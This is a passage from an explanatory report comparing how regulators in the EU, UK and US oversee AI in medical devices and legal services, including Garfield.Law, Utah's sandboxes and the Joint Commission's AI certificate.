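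- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law

Medical devices are in the second group, so their makers have an extra year to comply. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these requirements wouldn't apply directly, but the July amendment doesn't include that change.

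The AI Act regulates lawyers' use of AI much less. Its high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law or apply it to facts, but not the tools lawyers use to advise clients or draft documents.

The EU has done more than US states to settle liability. By December 9, 2026, member countries must apply a revised product liability directive that expressly treats software as a product, a point developers can still dispute in many American courts. A patient injured by defective software won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can also presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

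### The United Kingdom's device rules

Great Britain still uses device rules based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the British rules, manufacturers can place much diagnostic software in the lowest class and declare its compliance themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned for several years to move more of this software into higher classes, which would require outside review. Manufacturers can sell products with an EU CE mark in Great Britain until 2028 or 2030, depending on the certificate.

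Since June 2025, Britain has required manufacturers to run a more detailed system for monitoring medical devices after sale and to report serious incidents within 15 days at most. The MHRA can restrict the sale of an unsafe device or have it withdrawn.

The MHRA opened its AI Airlock in 2024 to work out what evidence it should ask for. Companies test their products with the regulator and other experts, in simulations or in controlled use in the health service. The first group of products included Philips software that drafts part of a radiology report, and a Newton's Tree service that monitors other companies' AI for declining performance. A second group included software that writes notes during medical appointments.

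The Airlock mainly produces knowledge for the regulator. Unlike Utah's agreements, it doesn't exempt companies from the law, and a company that completes it still needs the usual authorisation to sell its product. This makes the Airlock safer for patients than Utah's trials, but less informative about what happens when software acts with little supervision.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care, and asked for recommendations in 2026. The commission can't change the law. Until ministers amend the regulations, a manufacturer has to follow the existing device rules, regardless of what it learned in the Airlock.

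### Garfield.Law

England has gone further in law than in medicine. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

Suppose a plumber has an unpaid invoice for £900. She uploads it, along with any contract. The system checks whether she has a claim, whether the deadline for suing has passed and whether the customer seems able to pay. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that a polite reminder costs £2 and a formal letter threatening a claim costs £7.50. If the customer disputes the bill, the system drafts a reply. It can then prepare the claim, the bundle of documents for trial and a written argument. The plumber has to approve each step, and the system doesn't speak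 in court.

The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the company, Garfield.Law Limited, rather than its AI, as the licence holder from March 14, 2025, and its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, as head of legal practice. The licence is much broader than the service, covering court appearances, probate and some property documents as well as the conduct of litigation. The register lists only the general conditions that apply to firms of this type.

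The practical limits came from the SRA's eight-month review of the product, the people and the risks. The SRA said it sought reassurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, because language models often invent it. The firm also agreed to closer oversight during the launch.

This evidence was more about how the firm would control errors than how often the system made them. The SRA's announcement gave no error rate, pass mark or comparison with human solicitors. Young said he had spent two years building and testing the system and could measure the quality of its results, but outsiders can't judge those results without seeing them.

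The Law Gazette reported that at launch Young personally checked every output and planned to move to risk-based sampling. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a year later the firm still had a lawyer check every document that a language model had helped to write. Garfield's lawyers, like Doctronic's physicians in Utah, have kept reviewing everything for longer than the label "AI-driven" might suggest.

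Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change anything, and that their checks may soon cause more problems than they prevent. He could be right if his lawyers' changes spoil good documents more often than they fix bad ones. But he would have to publish how often each happens to show it, and his firm stands to save money by ending the reviews.

Liability is the clearest part of the arrangement. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance, with a minimum for this kind of company of £3 million for any one claim. That is ample for a dispute over a £900 invoice, but insurers can sometimes treat many related claims as one. If a software fault caused hundreds of clients to miss a deadline, a single limit could then apply to all their claims together.

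The results so far are encouraging but provide little evidence of quality. Garfield has said that clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a freelance consultant won £7,000 with its help in 2026 after a three-hour hearing. A fair test would compare Garfield's clients with similar creditors who used a solicitor or represented themselves. Many of Garfield's clients would otherwise have given up on the debt, so even a system somewhat worse than a solicitor could help them.

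### Other firms in England

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which advises on visas and citizenship, in February 2026. News reports often call it an AI firm, but Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that it follows fixed legal rules instead of generating answers with a language model. The same facts should therefore always lead to the same result. But the lawyer Sönke Lund told Thomas that the system may not recognise when a case involves an exception that its rules don't cover.

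LawFairy Services holds the licence, while a separate company that the SRA doesn't regulate builds the software, according to The Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*. If the software gives bad advice, the client can hold the licensed firm responsible, but the regulator has less direct power over the people who could fix the fault. Lund also doubts that existing complaints systems are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgment.

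Conclusive Legal joined these firms in November 2026, when it launched an AI-powered but "human first" service for fixed-price litigation, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

Many AI legal businesses don't need the SRA's permission. In England and Wales, only "reserved" activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation, and general legal advice isn't one of them. A chatbot company can advise a worker about unfair dismissal without a licence, though it can't conduct the worker's case. The government seems comfortable with this. In December 2026 it praised four companies for using AI to improve access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). Clients of those three don't get the compulsory insurance that protects Garfield's clients.

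The SRA has kept its old rule for solicitors who use AI themselves. Its August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), points out that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Supervisors can face discipline if a junior colleague gives a court invented citations. The notice also warns that putting a client's letters into a public chatbot may permanently destroy the legal privilege that keeps them secret. The SRA received 42 reports of possible misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

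### Legal-service experiments in the United States

Most US states prohibit companies from giving legal advice without a lawyer, whether through people or software, and allow only lawyers to own law firms. Utah and Arizona have loosened these rules, although neither did so mainly for AI.

The Utah Supreme Court opened a test programme for legal services in 2020, separate from the state's AI prescribing trials. It lets approved companies try new kinds of ownership and service, including software that gives legal help. Applicants describe the service and its risks, and riskier services get closer monitoring. The court's staff then look for clients who got a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failed to use a legal right because of bad advice, or bought an unnecessary service. Companies report data and complaints, and the court can end a company's authorisation.

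This is one of the few regimes that make continued permission depend on what happens to clients. Its main difficulty is that clients often can't recognise bad legal work, so few complaints may be weak evidence that the work is good. A review of randomly sampled files by experienced lawyers would give better evidence.

Arizona grants a permanent type of licence instead. Since 2021, people who aren't lawyers have been able to own law firms there if the Arizona Supreme Court licenses the firm. The court examines the owners and the business, and each firm needs a lawyer responsible for compliance. Eudia, an AI company, opened a law firm under these rules in 2025. The licence doesn't allow Eudia's software to practise law, and the firm's lawyers remain subject to the usual professional duties.

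The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has taken a different approach by making one company's claims of professional ability depend on measured performance. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order of February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order applies only to DoNotPay and restricts its advertising, not its software.

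### Certificates for hospitals

Private organisations have also begun to issue credentials. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits US hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI in June 2025 to bring common AI practices to more than 80 percent of US health care organisations. Their first guidance, issued in September 2025, recommended that hospitals set AI policies, validate tools locally and monitor them (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health*, 2025).

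In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certificate in the responsible use of AI for hospitals and health systems that can show they have suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* notes that the certificate is voluntary and open to hospitals the Joint Commission doesn't accredit. In July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn one, after a review of its AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training.

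The certificate doesn't cover individual AI products or uses, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A certified hospital could therefore still use a sepsis tool that misses most cases. But it should be more likely to discover the problem, because the guidance calls for the kind of local testing that exposed the failings of Epic's first model in Michigan. The programme is only a few months old, so it isn't yet clear whether certified hospitals catch more failures.

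Small hospitals will also find the certificate harder to earn than large networks will, because they have fewer patients on whom to validate tools and may have nobody to write the policies. This would matter more if certification became mandatory in practice. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, accepts the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its standards. If the Joint Commission added its AI requirements to that accreditation, many hospitals would have little choice but to meet them.

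### Is a test score enough anywhere?

None of these regimes accepts a professional exam or general benchmark score as sufficient. The FDA comes closest in that it can clear a device whose performance data come entirely from stored images. But those tests concern the device's stated use, and the manufacturer must also run a quality system and show that the device is equivalent to an earlier one. Under the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, clinical confirmation would still follow benchmarking. The SRA didn't announce any exam for Garfield's software, though the solicitors who answer for it had to qualify in the usual way.

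None of these regulators has given an AI system a licence like a practitioner's. Where a licence exists, a company or a human holds it, and even the failed Idaho and Iowa bills would have licensed companies.

Regulators have mostly extended their existing systems, in which device agencies review products and professional regulators hold their licensees responsible. Measured performance matters most in Utah, where the state's prescribing trials and the court's legal programme both depend on results from real cases. The prescribing trials rely on those results less than their design suggests, because physicians have so far kept reviewing the AI's decisions.

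| Regime | Who holds the permission | Evidence required | Checks afterwards | Who can withdraw it | Main ground of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Manufacturer | Usually equivalence to an earlier device | Reports of malfunctions and injuries | FDA | Cleared product |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer | Clinical evaluation, with outside review above Class I | Audits, safety reports | Notified body; national authorities can ban sales | Cleared product |
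| British device rules | Manufacturer | Clinical evaluation, often without outside review | Monitoring, incident reports | MHRA can stop sales | Cleared product |
| Utah AI prescribing | Company | Agreement with physicians on real cases | Review of every case, then samples | State AI office | Licensed human now, measured performance later |
| California title law | Nobody | None | Investigations by licensing boards | No permission to withdraw | Licensed human |
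| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapist | Therapist's own qualifications | State investigations and fines | State licensing department | Licensed human |
| SRA and Garfield.Law | Law firm | Review of the product, people and controls | Monitoring by the SRA | SRA | Licensed human |
| Utah legal programme | Company | Description of the service and its risks | Data on harm to clients | Utah Supreme Court | Measured performance |
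| Arizona law firm licence | Law firm | Review of the owners and business | Compliance lawyer, court oversight | Arizona Supreme Court | Licensed human |
| Joint Commission certificate | Hospital | Governance and monitoring processes | Reviews by the Joint Commission | Joint Commission | Hospital's own controls, outside the four grounds |
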